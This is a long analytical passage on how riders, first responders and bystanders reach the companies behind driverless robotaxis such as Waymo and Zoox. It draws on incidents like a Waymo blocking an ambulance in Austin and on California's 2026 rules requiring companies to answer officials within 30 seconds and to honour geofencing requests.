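Some riders press the emergency button when there is no emergency. In the interviews for *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, passengers reported pressing it on 28 of 62 test rides (45%) to find out what it did. The rate would surely be lower on a paid trip to work, but robotaxi companies keep opening in new cities, and many of their passengers are riding for the first time. If curious riders account for a large share of urgent calls, agents will learn to expect false alarms,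 and riders with real emergencies will get worse help.

Innovation Salzburg describes a trial in which 16 passengers rode in shuttles with no staff on board, watched only by a supervisor in a control center. Researchers exposed them to a disruptive fellow passenger, an overfull vehicle and a simulated breakdown, and asked afterward how safe they had felt. The trial can reveal problems that designers had not thought of, but 16 people are too few to show how often passengers would call for help.

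In *Transparent internal human machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles*, Brandt and colleagues (2024) studied automatic emergency stops. Participants in an online study took the role of passengers and evaluated displays that gave different amounts of information about the automation and its reasons. Such displays could prevent some requests for help, for example by telling a rider that the car has stopped for a fire engine, and prompt others, for example by showing "road clear" when there is a barrier ahead.

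None of these studies seems to have measured how long riders wait to contact anyone after they notice a problem with the car's driving, which would be the most useful figure for robotaxis.

### Riders who cannot ask

*Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a paper on how remote staff could guide automated vehicles, suggests giving passengers a larger role, such as describing something the remote operator cannot see or getting out to move a branch off the road. The paper warns that children and people who are sick or drunk may not make safe decisions. Many of these people would also have trouble calling for help.

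#### Disability, language and age

Waymo tests its app with the screen readers that blind people use, and an audio setting explains events during the ride, such as why the car is yielding. Riders who cannot hear or speak can contact support by chat or email. Riders who need a wheelchair-accessible van can order one through the app, but it comes with a human driver from a partner company, whom they can ask for help.

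Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, argue that accessibility also requires two-way communication with the vehicle. In their example, a car parks correctly beside a curb ramp but does not detect construction equipment blocking the ramp, so the passenger has to get the car to move. They also recommend sound or touch cues for people with impaired vision and simpler instructions for people with cognitive disabilities. Being told the car is "looking for a safe spot" may mean little to a frightened passenger who needs to hear "stay in your seat".

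Some riders may also be unable to read the car's screen. Waymo's cars can display Spanish or Chinese, but they use the language of the phone that booked the ride. A grandmother who reads only Chinese may therefore see an English screen if her grandson booked the car on a phone set to English.

In California, Waymo's account holders must be at least 18, and younger passengers must travel with an adult account holder. Waymo has asked the commission to lift its ban on unaccompanied minors, arguing in its January filing that the risks are broadly similar to those of ride-hailing services and public transit. That is probably true of many risks, but a bus or an Uber has a driver who can see that a child is upset. In a robotaxi, the child may have to press the button to get help.

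#### Sleeping passengers

The best evidence about riders who cannot ask for help concerns those who have fallen asleep. Austin had 99 calls in nine months, or roughly one every three days. Officials there said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, according to TTNews, but San Francisco's own officials did not disclose a number when reporters asked. Before Waymo's expansion, during trials in San Francisco, staff at Cruise, a robotaxi company backed by General Motors, called 911 three times within a couple of months because riders did not answer the car's voice link. Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* reported that the riders were asleep.

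When a trip ends and the passenger does not get out, a remote assistant usually speaks through the car's speakers and checks the cabin cameras. If the passenger still does not respond, company rules often require the assistant to call 911. Austin's dispatchers then need to know whether the passenger is breathing. If the assistant cannot tell, the dispatchers send help for a possible heart attack.

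Only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to the hospital, which would be about three people from the 99 calls in Austin. The calls burden the emergency services, but the low rate does not show that the assistants were wrong to make them. An assistant with only a microphone and a camera cannot shake a silent passenger's shoulder to check on them within seconds, as a taxi driver can, and so cannot safely assume that the passenger only needs waking.

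Waiting longer before calling would reduce false alarms but delay help for the few riders who are really ill. Firefighters woke Ditto Kasendar nearly an hour after his trip ended, and it is unclear how much of that time passed before anyone looked and how much the assistant spent trying to wake him. He was fine and told reporters that the experience made him more likely to ride with Waymo, but the same delay could have been disastrous for someone having a stroke.

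Automatic checks can also detect trouble during a trip, including when a rider might be unable to report it. In December 2025, a woman on her way to a San Francisco hospital gave birth in the back of a Waymo. The car had detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant called to check on her and then contacted 911.

A passenger who quietly loses consciousness five minutes into a 40-minute ride is harder to notice. The passenger may make no unusual movements, and the trip will not be overdue for another 35 minutes. Even an agent who happened to check the camera might see only a person with closed eyes, which is common on late-night rides.

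## Requests from police, firefighters and paramedics

Waymo designed its cars to respond to some police signals without help from staff. According to Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024), the cars recognize emergency vehicles by their appearance, lights and sirens, and yield to them whether they are approaching from ahead, behind or the side. If a police car flashes its lights behind a Waymo, the Waymo should pull over somewhere safe and stay there until the traffic stop ends. It can unlock its doors and lower its windows so that a company representative can talk with the officer, who may then confirm that the car can drive on.

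First responders have to contact the company when a driverless car doesn't move out of their way. The crew of a fire engine can't tell whether the car failed to detect the siren or detected it but couldn't find a way out of the road.

### Contacting the company

Waymo asks first responders who call its hotline for their name and agency, the car's number and license plate, and anything they know about its location. An officer beside the car can read out the plate, but an ambulance driver stuck three vehicles back may not be able to see it, and a dispatcher across town may know only that a white Waymo is blocking a street.

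The QR code on the windows and the call buttons on the steering wheel are quicker than the hotline for someone at the scene. Waymo asks only hotline callers to identify the vehicle by plate or location, presumably because a call through the car already identifies it.

Responders can contact Zoox through a phone number shown on both ends of the vehicle or an audio link in the doors. According to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), a button beside the door lights up white with the word "HELP" when pressing it will connect the caller to a remote operator. Operators can also play recorded messages to people outside, such as a warning that the vehicle is about to move or a message that they can approach.

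Zoox tells responders not to treat passengers as its representatives. This is sensible, since a passenger may know less about the vehicle than the officer does. But it leaves an officer at a traffic stop with nobody at the scene who can answer for the vehicle, so even a simple question has to go to someone remote.

### Stopping a Waymo is easier than moving it

Waymo's Jaguar will not drive itself if a door is open, an airbag has deployed, the parking brake is on or the car is in Park. Opening a door is the easiest way for a responder to stop it from driving itself, because the gear selector and parking brake cannot be operated by hand while automated driving is on. Waymo can unlock the doors remotely, but it tells responders to call only if there is time and no sign of smoke, fire or an overheating battery. If they need to get in immediately, it tells them to break a window. At least one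 door should stay open until somebody has turned the car off or cut its 12-volt power.

A firefighter can immobilize a Waymo without anyone's permission but needs Waymo's consent to drive it away. The firefighter asks a Waymo representative to authorize manual mode, follows the instructions, and may have to prove their identity. The firefighter can then check that automated driving is off by changing gear, because the gears don't respond until it is. The Culver City Police Department (2024) gave its officers much the same steps in a training bulletin.

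Requiring consent stops anyone who can open a door from driving off in the car, perhaps with a passenger in the back. But an ambulance crew blocked by a Waymo needs the car to move, and an open door only keeps it stationary, so the crew depends on an employee answering the call.

In its guide for responders, Waymo tells them to move the car off the road by any appropriate means if nobody at the company answers in an emergency, and warns that this will probably damage the car's sensors. A crew on its way to a cardiac arrest shouldn't worry about the sensors. Pushing a car with people inside is a harder decision, and the crew would first have to check whether anyone is in it.

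### A vehicle that nobody can drive

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, and its front and back look identical. Only a remote operator or a Zoox employee at the scene can turn off its automated driving. Officers can check whether automated driving is on by looking at the indicator lights on each end of the vehicle. The lights are green when the vehicle is driving itself and unlit, orange or purple when it is not.

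| What the responder wants to do | Waymo's Jaguar | Zoox's robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to the company | Hotline, QR code or steering-wheel button | Phone number or audio link in the door |
| Check whether automated driving is on | Try to change gear | Look at the lights on the ends |
| Make sure it stays still | Open a door | Call an operator, who confirms that it has stopped and turns off automated driving |
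| Get inside | Ask staff to unlock it, or break a window | Press the door button; if that fails, break the glass and pull the release handle |
| Drive it away | Ask staff for manual mode, then drive | Not possible |
| Remove it if it cannot drive | Tow it on a flatbed truck | Tow it, preferably on a flatbed truck |
| Move it when no staff are available | Push or drag it, with likely sensor damage | Push it with a vehicle's push bumper, with a risk of sensor damage |

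A Zoox is probably easier for responders to get into than a Waymo. Pressing a green button once opens the Zoox's doors, whereas responders at a locked Waymo have to contact an employee or break the glass. Zoox also designed its vehicle to unlock the doors after a collision, although the doors may have power for only about five minutes.

A Waymo is much easier to remove from a road than a Zoox. If a Zoox cannot move under its own power, a crew has to chock its wheels, attach straps, put skates under all four tires and winch the 5,842-pound vehicle onto a truck. The skates are necessary because even Zoox's own team at the scene cannot release the electronic parking brake. Zoox's remote staff may be able to get a stopped vehicle moving again before it has to be towed, but a police officer cannot take over if they fail.

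### The ambulance in Austin

The Waymo that blocked an ambulance during the Austin shooting in March 2026 was picking up a passenger nearby. It tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways in the road. A bystander filmed the scene for nearly two minutes, and the approximate times below come from Axios' description of that video.

| Time in the video | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The car is across the road, and people nearby are shouting at it to move |
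| 0:30 | A police officer arrives and scans the QR code |
| 1:00 | The officer has opened the car and climbed into the front seat |
| Just under 2:00 | The officer has turned off automated driving and driven the car into a parking garage |

Waymo said the episode took less than three minutes, so up to about a minute of it isn't in the video. If all of that time came before filming started, the car may have been in the way for a minute and a half before anyone contacted the company.

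People quickly noticed that the car was stuck. A woman pleaded with it to go, and a man suggested getting into it. But Axios doesn't mention a call from either of them, and the QR code was probably no help to people who didn't know what it was for. Nobody there knew how to report the problem until a trained officer arrived.

The officer scanned the code, reached Waymo, got the car open and sat down in about 30 seconds, so somebody must have answered in less time than that.

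Moving the car was the slowest part of the recorded episode. It took nearly a minute, even with the officer in the driver's seat and Waymo's specialists on the line. That time included the drive to the garage, so the road may have been clear a little earlier. The rest was spent turning off the automated driving, a step an ordinary car would not have needed.

It is unclear whether Waymo already knew about the problem in Austin when the officer scanned the code. The car may have requested help itself when it got stuck, and a remote assistant may already have been looking at the scene. The incident therefore can't be counted as a problem that the company's systems missed. Koopman, commenting on the incident, said that people can "muddle through" an unfamiliar situation, where machine learning is at its worst. This may explain why the car stopped, but it doesn't show whether the car asked for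 help.

The ambulance took another route, and the police said the delay had no serious consequences. A spokesperson for the local emergency medical service said its responders are trained to handle stopped driverless cars. Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, called the blockage an "unacceptable operational failure". I see no real conflict between these statements.

The officer followed the procedure well, but it still took about a minute and a half of the officer's time at a mass shooting, and a crew with no other route would have had to wait.

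### Complaints and training

Officials in San Francisco and Austin told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that such problems are not rare, according to AI Directory's summary of a Wired report. They met privately with the agency before California's new rules took effect in July 2026. The head of San Francisco's fire department said that Waymos were frequently blocking fire station exits, and the city's leaders described "backsliding" after earlier improvements. Austin officials said that reaching Waymo's remote staff had sometimes taken longer than before.

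An Austin police leader also complained that the cars often ignored officers' hand signals, despite what Waymo had told first responders. A hand signal is the fastest request an officer can make, since it takes a second or two and needs no phone. An officer directing traffic at a crash may have to signal dozens of drivers, and if one car doesn't understand, the officer has to leave the others to deal with it.

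These are secondhand accounts from officials, without counts or response times, so they can't show how often the problems occur. But Waymo's later recall, in November 2026, gives some support to the complaint about hand signals, because it covered intersections where people direct traffic by hand.

Waymo replied that it values responders' feedback and has trained more than 35,000 of them. On its page for first responders, Waymo says this training was in person and covered more than 150 agencies. It also offers a free online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association, a group of state road safety offices. According to Smart Cities Dive, the course has three modules, which cover how Waymo's cars respond to emergency vehicles, how to approach the cars, and how to free passengers or disconnect a battery.

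The training is probably useful, and the Austin officer seems to have known what to do as soon as he arrived. But the total doesn't show what share of officers on duty on a given night have had it, or how much they remember a year later. Officers may also need to learn several companies' procedures. An officer in San Francisco has to remember that opening a door keeps a Waymo still, and that a Zoox with green lights is driving itself.

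Training also can't resolve the complaint about hand signals. The officials wanted cars that recognize the signals, but training teaches officers what to do when a car doesn't.

### California's 30-second rule

After complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, California passed a law in 2024 that gives first responders a right to a quick answer. It added section 38751 to the state's Vehicle Code, which took effect on July 1, 2026. The text published by FindLaw requires companies to provide:

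- a dedicated phone line, free to public agencies, whenever one of their driverless cars is on a public road, with a remote human operator picking up within 30 seconds;
- a two-way voice device in each car, through which an official nearby can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds of asking;
- operators on both channels who can immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs;
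- access to the manual override, in cars that have one, so that police and firefighters can stop or move the car in an emergency, and training in how to use it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made these duties conditions for a permit. Its rules for commercial services, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require companies to certify from July 1 that they meet these conditions. The state approved the rules on April 28, 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* also gives July 1 as the date the emergency provisions came into force.

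A person must answer within 30 seconds, so a recorded greeting followed by a long wait would not comply. This is a large change from December 2025, when Waymo left one San Francisco dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes. But California's law sets no time limit for moving the car. The response in Austin, where the law does not apply, would probably have met the 30-second limit, and the ambulance would still have been stuck while the officer worked out how to drive the Waymo away.

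#### What the operator must know and be able to do

Under the statute, the operator who answers a call must have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". Nobody can follow thousands of cars at once, so this presumably means the operator must be able to quickly bring up any car a caller asks about. The DMV's version requires awareness only of "the autonomous vehicle".

The statute also requires companies to monitor the status of every car continuously, but they may still be able to leave cars without people watching them until the cars send a help request. The DMV asks only for "a system and process" that monitors the vehicle and its communication link, which software could do without detecting that a car is blocking a fire station.

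The list of the operator's powers uses "or", so on a literal reading a company might comply even if its operators could only immobilize a car. That power would be useless to an ambulance crew blocked by a car that has already stopped. The legislature surely meant operators to be able to clear the road as well. Operators can do this for a Waymo by authorizing manual mode, but an official cannot drive a Zoox, so the operator has to get it to move.

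California also requires remote assistants to be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there, which could help passengers. The California DMV (2026) included this requirement in its January draft of the testing rules. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing, lists the same ability among the final requirements. An employee with this ability could have stopped Mike Johns's circling car at once. However, the rule covers remote assistants, and a passenger's call goes first to rider support.

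#### Who gets the override

The phone line and voice device are for any "emergency response official", which includes dispatchers, police officers and other first responders. The section on the override mentions only law enforcement and firefighters. An earlier draft of the DMV's testing rules seems to have included override training for all first responders, before the department narrowed it to match the statute.

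An ambulance crew from a separate service has a right to a quick answer but no clear right to training in how to move the car. This gap may be small in practice, because many paramedics work for fire departments. In Austin, though, the blocked vehicle was an ambulance, and its crew had to rely on a police officer or find another way around.

The law also leaves open whether Waymo can keep requiring consent before it enables manual mode. "Access to the override system" could mean a switch that a firefighter can use alone, or quick approval from an operator. According to the Assembly's paper, companies' plans for first responders must explain how to remove a car independently or together with remote staff, which seems to allow either.

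#### The voice device

Zoox's door audio fits the requirement for a voice device well, since an officer can use it from outside without a phone. Waymo's older arrangement less clearly meets the requirement, because its QR code requires the officer's own phone and its steering-wheel buttons are inside a car that may be locked. Waymo may have added another option since its 2024 guide, or may argue that a QR code that starts a call is enough.

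A company could also challenge the requirement. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that rules about equipment in cars may encroach on the federal government's authority over vehicle design. If a court agreed, the requirement for a voice device would be at risk, but the one for a phone line would probably be safer because it concerns staffing.

#### Exceptions

The law applies only to vehicles operating with no human operator on board, so it does not cover a robotaxi with a safety driver. Commercial trucks of 10,001 pounds or more are exempt from the requirements for a voice device and override access, but they still need the phone line. Passenger vehicles of the same weight are not exempt.

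### Keeping cars out of an emergency

The same law lets a dispatcher, police officer or other official send the company an emergency geofencing message before any car is in the way. The message identifies an area by address, intersection, coordinates or another ordinary description. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

The law gives the company two minutes to issue the direction but sets no deadline for the cars to leave, so AI Directory's summary overstates the rule when it says cars must leave within two minutes. At 25 miles per hour, a car can travel more than three-quarters of a mile in that time, so one that was three-quarters of a mile from a fire when the message arrived could reach it before the company had to act.

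In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV put the duty more strongly, saying that cars inside the area must exit, that no more may enter, and that violations could lead to permit restrictions or suspension. But a car that is already stuck cannot leave, so somebody would still have to call about it.

The official sets how long the restriction lasts and can extend it. The California DMV first proposed keeping cars out until the agency that requested the restriction lifted it, but changed this after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the statute, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The final version prevents a forgotten message from closing a street to robotaxis for weeks. But emergencies often last longer than expected, and a busy incident commander may forget to extend the restriction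 while firefighters are still in the road.

An agency also has to prepare in advance. It notifies a company that it wants to send these messages, and the company then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide the necessary information. A fire department that had not already done this could not start using the system during a fire.

A geofencing message might have kept the Waymo away from the Austin shooting, if Texas had had the same rule and a dispatcher had sent one early enough. Keeping a car away is better than anything improved call answering could achieve. But it requires a dispatcher to remember robotaxis in the first minutes of a mass shooting, when there are more urgent things to do. Cities could have their dispatch software send the message automatically for certain types of emergency.

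### Whether companies comply

There seems to be no public record yet of how quickly companies have answered first responders since July 1, or how often officials have sent geofencing messages. The certifications are somewhat credible because companies sign them under penalty of perjury, but they describe what a company has set up rather than how it performs on a busy night.

In new reports to the DMV, companies must include each "vehicle immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and has to be retrieved or driven by a person at the scene or a remote driver. The report states how many minutes the car was stopped before a person drove it, what the company tried first, and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle.

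A case like Austin's would count because an officer drove the car away, but a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for five minutes and then moved on a remote assistant's advice apparently would not. The Assembly's list of required details also omits when a responder first called and when somebody answered, so the reports could show that a car blocked a fire engine for six minutes without showing how much of that time the responder spent waiting for the company to answer.

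Police can now create their own record when a driverless car does not respond to them. An officer who sees an apparent traffic violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as dangerous. Inside Global Tech dates this power from July 1, 2026, while the Assembly's paper gives January 1. The notice carries no set penalty. Officers do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may learn of a violation only from the company responsible.

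The DMV has the most leverage when a company wants to expand, because it cannot approve driving in new conditions unless the company certifies full compliance. Commercial permits have no expiry date, so a company that didn't expand could avoid this check, but Waymo keeps adding new areas. The department can also cut a company's fleet, hours or territory, whereas its earlier rules allowed it only to suspend or revoke a permit.

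IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that another state law will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and will require stronger operator support from 2028. Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) gives the same threshold. Thirty minutes is about ten times as long as the whole Austin episode, so the fines will apply to companies that abandon a car in the road but not to most shorter blockages.

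Federal regulators warned robotaxi companies in July 2026 to stop blocking first responders, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). Texas now requires emergency response plans, EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports. A bill in Congress would set national standards for keeping driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

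## Requests from bystanders and other road users

California's 30-second rule covers only calls from officials. A driver stuck behind a stopped Waymo or a resident whose driveway it is blocking has no right to a quick answer. They can call the company's general support line, fill in a web form, call the city or 911, or try to talk to someone through the car.

### Calling or writing to Waymo

In July 2026, San José Spotlight, a local news site, and its partner Gigafact published a fact check called *Is there a phone number residents can call to remotely move a Waymo?* They answered yes. Callers to Waymo's support line, 1-844-261-3753, go through a phone tree to reach general support. Residents can also call a second number, which goes to Google, or send a request through Waymo's website.

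Bystanders can call a Waymo support number to ask for a car to be moved, but the agent who answers probably has to find a colleague who can advise the automated driving system (ADS). Waymo's public documents describe general support as taking reports, not as advising the ADS.

Calling the company sometimes works. Terry Pickering, who lives in Scottsdale, Arizona, said in a CNN report carried by KGUN 9 that he had called Waymo five times in a month about five cars stopped in the middle of the street. "They move it out of the way, but only after I call them," he said. The cars were waiting for their next booking, so probably nothing triggered a request for help. If Pickering is right that they stood there for hours, Waymo's systems may well have missed the problem until he reported it.

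Writing to Waymo is slower than phoning. On its contact page, *How can we help you?*, Waymo says to expect a response within 24 hours and to phone about anything more urgent. The page lists lost items, refunds, collisions, privacy and trip feedback, but not a car that is blocking the road. On another Waymo form, people can comment on a car's driving by entering where and when it happened. This works for past incidents, but the form has no field for a license plate and no way to mark a problem as ongoing. Someone who is blocked in needs a faster answer. In The Mary Sue's *‘You get trapped’*, a woman says that Waymos keep parking in front of driveways in her neighborhood.

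### From the phone tree to someone who can act

A driver stuck behind a stopped Waymo probably has to search for the support number on her phone, because Waymo's *Contact Support* page first lists the car's screen and the app, which are of little use to someone without a trip. She then has to get through a menu built mainly for customers. Waymo gives a typical answer time of 60 seconds for riders who call or chat through the app, but it doesn't seem to publish one for the public line.

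When another driver calls for help, the agent has to work out which car the call is about. A rider's call is normally linked to a trip, but another driver has to give a street and, ideally, a plate number. This is harder when several Waymos are involved. In December 2025, two of them touched at low speed while turning around in a dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third could not get past, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral*. A caller could have given any of the three plate numbers, and the agent would still have had to work out which car needed to move first.

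The agent then has to pass the report to Remote Assistance, the Event Response Team or roadside assistance. This handover is as poorly documented as the one from rider support, and it is unclear whether general support agents can see that a car has been standing still for ten minutes. An agent who cannot see this may log the call as a complaint instead of passing it on, and the driver would have no way of knowing.

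If the report reaches Remote Assistance, the car may already have sent its own request, and the report then adds little unless it moves that request up the queue. Remote Assistance's advice may also fail, and then somebody has to drive to the car. Evangelica Cuevas, who owns a towing company in Los Angeles, told the Washington Post (Bonos, *When robot taxis get stuck*, December 2025) that her crews don't always get a stuck Waymo's exact location and can spend 10 minutes to an hour looking for it. Waymo replied in the same story that a backup source of GPS data keeps its cars trackable. A bystander who was still on the line could tell the crew where the car was.

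Calls from staff at San Francisco's Traffic Management Center to Waymo about stalled cars have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources*, which draws on data that the magazine Fast Company obtained. This gives a rough idea of how long a request for help can take. A member of the public might well wait longer, because the center's staff call regularly and presumably know what to tell the company, though the two may use different lines. The length of a call is also not the same as the time until the car moves, since the car could leave before the call ends or still be there afterward.

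### Fifty minutes behind two Waymos

*‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* (Wilson, 2026), an article on the car site Motor1, describes a TikTok video that Emily Offenkrantz posted on May 20, 2026. In the video, she says she has been stuck between two Waymos for 50 minutes and has just called 911. The dispatcher told her that someone had already called about the cars and that an officer was on the way. A month later, more than 4 million people had watched the video.

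One of the Waymos then started backing up, and Offenkrantz feared it would hit someone. Its move opened a gap, and a woman got out of the car behind and guided her through it. Wilson doesn't mention an officer arriving before Offenkrantz left.

This is her account, and Waymo does not seem to have given its own. Wilson asked her and Waymo for comment, but the article includes no reply. Guessing Headlights' *Woman Trapped by Two Rogue Waymo Robotaxis for Nearly an Hour* places the incident in California and quotes Waymo only on an unrelated pause in its freeway service.

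The reported wait of 50 minutes is a little doubtful. Offenkrantz said that the lights had gone through "probably 10" cycles, which would make each cycle five minutes long. Traffic lights usually take two minutes or less. She may have missed some cycles, or the wait may have been closer to 20 minutes, which is still a long time for two cars to block a junction.

As with the ambulance in Austin, it is unclear whether Waymo already knew when she called. Both cars may have requested help long before then, and the one that reversed may have been following a remote assistant's advice. It is also unclear from the articles when the earlier caller contacted 911, or whether a dispatcher then contacted Waymo.

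Anyone can call Waymo's support line, although Guessing Headlights wrote that riders could have contacted support and a driver outside the cars could not. The same article later suggests that Offenkrantz called both the support line and the police, but it gives no details of a call to Waymo, and Wilson mentions only the call to 911. Offenkrantz got out because the driver behind her, who had no way to move the Waymos, helped her get around them.

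### Calling the city

San Francisco lets people report driverless cars through 311, its non-emergency service. On its page *Report autonomous vehicle incidents* (2024), the city asks for the time, place and company, or for a description or plate if the caller doesn't know the company. The caller gets a tracking number for the report, but the page includes no promise that anyone will contact the company while the car is still there. The city tells people to call 911 for an incident in progress.

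That advice is sensible if a car is blocking a fire engine but seems excessive for a blocked driveway. The 30-second rule may make 911 the fastest route in both cases, which gives a driver who wants a quick result a good reason to report a traffic jam as an emergency. The city then pays to answer calls on the company's behalf. One person who commented on Offenkrantz's video had called the police about a Waymo stuck in a turning lane, and wrote that the dispatcher "just sighed heavily" on hearing the company's name.

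### Talking to staff through the vehicle

Drivers stuck behind three Waymos in Atlanta in July 2026 cursed and yelled at the cars to move, according to Motor1. This might have worked with a human driver, but people outside a driverless car need another way to reach whoever is responsible for it.

Chris Bonelli, a communications manager at Waymo, told ATXtoday for *Behind the ride* that the car's front window rolls down after a crash so that the other driver or a police officer can talk to a support agent. The light on the car's roof also signals that the system has detected the collision, according to Waymo's instructions for witnesses. A witness who sees this signal therefore knows that the company has probably been alerted. Waymo doesn't describe a similar signal for a car that is merely stuck, although one could spare people a lot of unnecessary calls.

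Waymo's cars also have external speakers. An older Waymo help page mentions using them with bystanders when a rider feels threatened, and Bonos describes a car asking passers-by to close its door. Neither page states whether bystanders can reply.

Zoox has planned for bystanders in more detail. Its operators can play a recorded message telling people outside that ground support is on the way, which would have answered much of what Offenkrantz wanted to know. Other recordings invite people to come closer to the doors if they need to speak to Zoox, or to call the number on either end of the vehicle. There is also a warning that the vehicle is about to move, which would help anyone trying to squeeze past it.

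An operator with "situational awareness" has to trigger each of Zoox's spoken messages, so a bystander hears "call the number" only when somebody at the company is already looking at the scene. The phone number on the vehicle is more valuable because it works even when nobody at Zoox has noticed anything. A driver stuck behind the vehicle can also read the number without getting out, whereas using the audio link in the doors requires walking up to a vehicle that might start moving.

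A visible phone number doesn't guarantee a useful answer. There seem to be no public figures on how many bystanders call Zoox or how long they wait, and its fleet is much smaller than Waymo's. But a visible number saves bystanders from having to find out whom to call, and it would be cheap for Waymo to copy.

### Whether to believe the caller

A company that makes itself easy to reach will also get more bad reports. Some callers will be mistaken, for example about a car that is waiting for a pedestrian they can't see, or one that has driven off since they dialed. Others will call as a prank, or because they want to interfere with a car or the person in it. One of Zoox's recorded messages, labeled for a "bad actor", tells people to keep away and warns them that they are being recorded.

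If staff act on every report, they will sometimes disrupt a car that was driving properly, but if they check who is calling, people with real problems have to wait. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gets 1,000 reports of blocked roads in a week, 900 true and 100 false. Checking every caller to catch the 100 false reports would also delay the response to the 900 true ones.

- Checking who is calling takes three minutes. It stops half of the false reports, but 5% of the people with true ones give up.
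- Checking the car, by looking at its cameras and how long it has stood still, takes one minute. It catches 90% of the false reports, but the agent wrongly dismisses 2% of the true ones.

| What the staff do | True reports acted on | False reports acted on | Staff time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every report at once | 900 | 100 | None |
| Check who is calling | 855 | 50 | 50 hours |
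| Check the car | 882 | 10 | About 17 hours |

Verifying a caller's identity is a poor way to check a report about a car, because an honest person can be mistaken and a prankster can give a real name. The company can check the report directly using the car's cameras and position record. The check has to include how long the car has been stopped, because a stuck Waymo at a red light looks just like one that is waiting properly.

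The value of even the quick check depends on how common false reports are. In the example, the check prevents 90 mistaken interventions, but it also wrongly dismisses 18 true reports and delays the response to the other true reports by a minute. If only 10 of the 1,000 reports were false, it would prevent 9 mistaken interventions and wrongly dismiss about 20 true reports. Acting at once would then be better, unless a mistaken intervention did far more harm than a blocked road.

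The harm that could come from acting on a bystander's request depends on what the caller wants. Looking through a car's cameras disturbs nobody's trip, so an agent could do it for every report. Suggesting a new path is also fairly safe, since the ADS checks the suggestion against its sensors. Stopping a moving car with a passenger inside is riskier, and unlocking its doors or letting someone drive it is riskier still. Waymo may ask first responders to prove their identity before it enables manual mode, and it would be reckless to do less for a stranger. But a stranger who only wants the road cleared doesn't need the car stopped, unlocked or handed over, so the agent has little reason to delay the call by asking who they are.

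Several reports of the same car can also make up for not knowing who the callers are. When Offenkrantz called 911, the dispatcher already had a report about the same two Waymos. Two strangers who independently describe the same blocked junction are more convincing than one caller with a verified name. This works only if the reports reach the same place, but one driver may call Waymo, another may call 911, and a third may fill in the city's form.

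Calling through 911 partly avoids the problem, because the company can trust that a call on its dedicated line comes from a real dispatcher. But the dispatcher may know only what a stranger on the phone said, so the company should still look at the car.

### When passers-by do it themselves

Sometimes the car asks a passer-by for help. Late one night in December 2025, Don Adkins was walking along the Sunset Strip in Los Angeles when a synthetic voice from a stopped Waymo asked for someone to close its right rear door. Adkins told Bonos that the door looked closed to him and that he was going to ignore the request, until a driver stuck behind the car started honking. He pushed the door shut and the car drove away.

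The car had detected exactly what was wrong but couldn't fix it. Adkins closed the door, unpaid, because another person was annoyed. Waymo also pays workers through Honk, an app for roadside jobs, to close doors. Cuevas said she gets about $22 to $24 per door. A Waymo spokesperson said that door problems are "not too common". They may largely disappear as the company introduces cars with doors that close automatically.

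Bystanders who intervene without being asked can make things worse. In Atlanta, large numbers of empty Waymos were circling in and out of a cul-de-sac on Battleview Drive, and one resident put a children's safety sign in the street to keep them out. This worked, but at one point eight Waymos were stuck there trying to turn around, a neighbor told WSB-TV. The sign was a reasonable idea, since a human driver would have understood it and left. The residents could not have known how the cars would react, which is a good reason to give people someone to call before they try their own fix.

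### Freeing delivery robots by hand

Sidewalk delivery robots often need human help with snow, curbs and unpredictable street conditions, according to *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a paper on delivery robots and work in public space. The robots are small enough for a passer-by to push, so people often don't need to call anyone.

Anna Dobrosovestnova, a researcher at TU Wien in Vienna, has studied this kind of help most closely. *Do We Need Needy Robots?* (Dobrosovestnova and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the fieldwork she and her colleagues did in central Tallinn, Estonia, in December 2021. The main paper, *With a Little Help of Humans* (Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss, 2022), looked at people who voluntarily helped commercial delivery robots stuck in snow. The researchers watched encounters in the street, used their own experiences as evidence and analyzed online posts.

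Some people did stop to help. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), which reviews such findings, mentions passers-by clearing snow, removing obstacles and gently pushing robots. The Tallinn study was exploratory, so it shows that people help without being asked but not how often. Online posts are an especially unreliable guide to how often people help, because people are more likely to film a charming rescue than a robot that everyone walks past.

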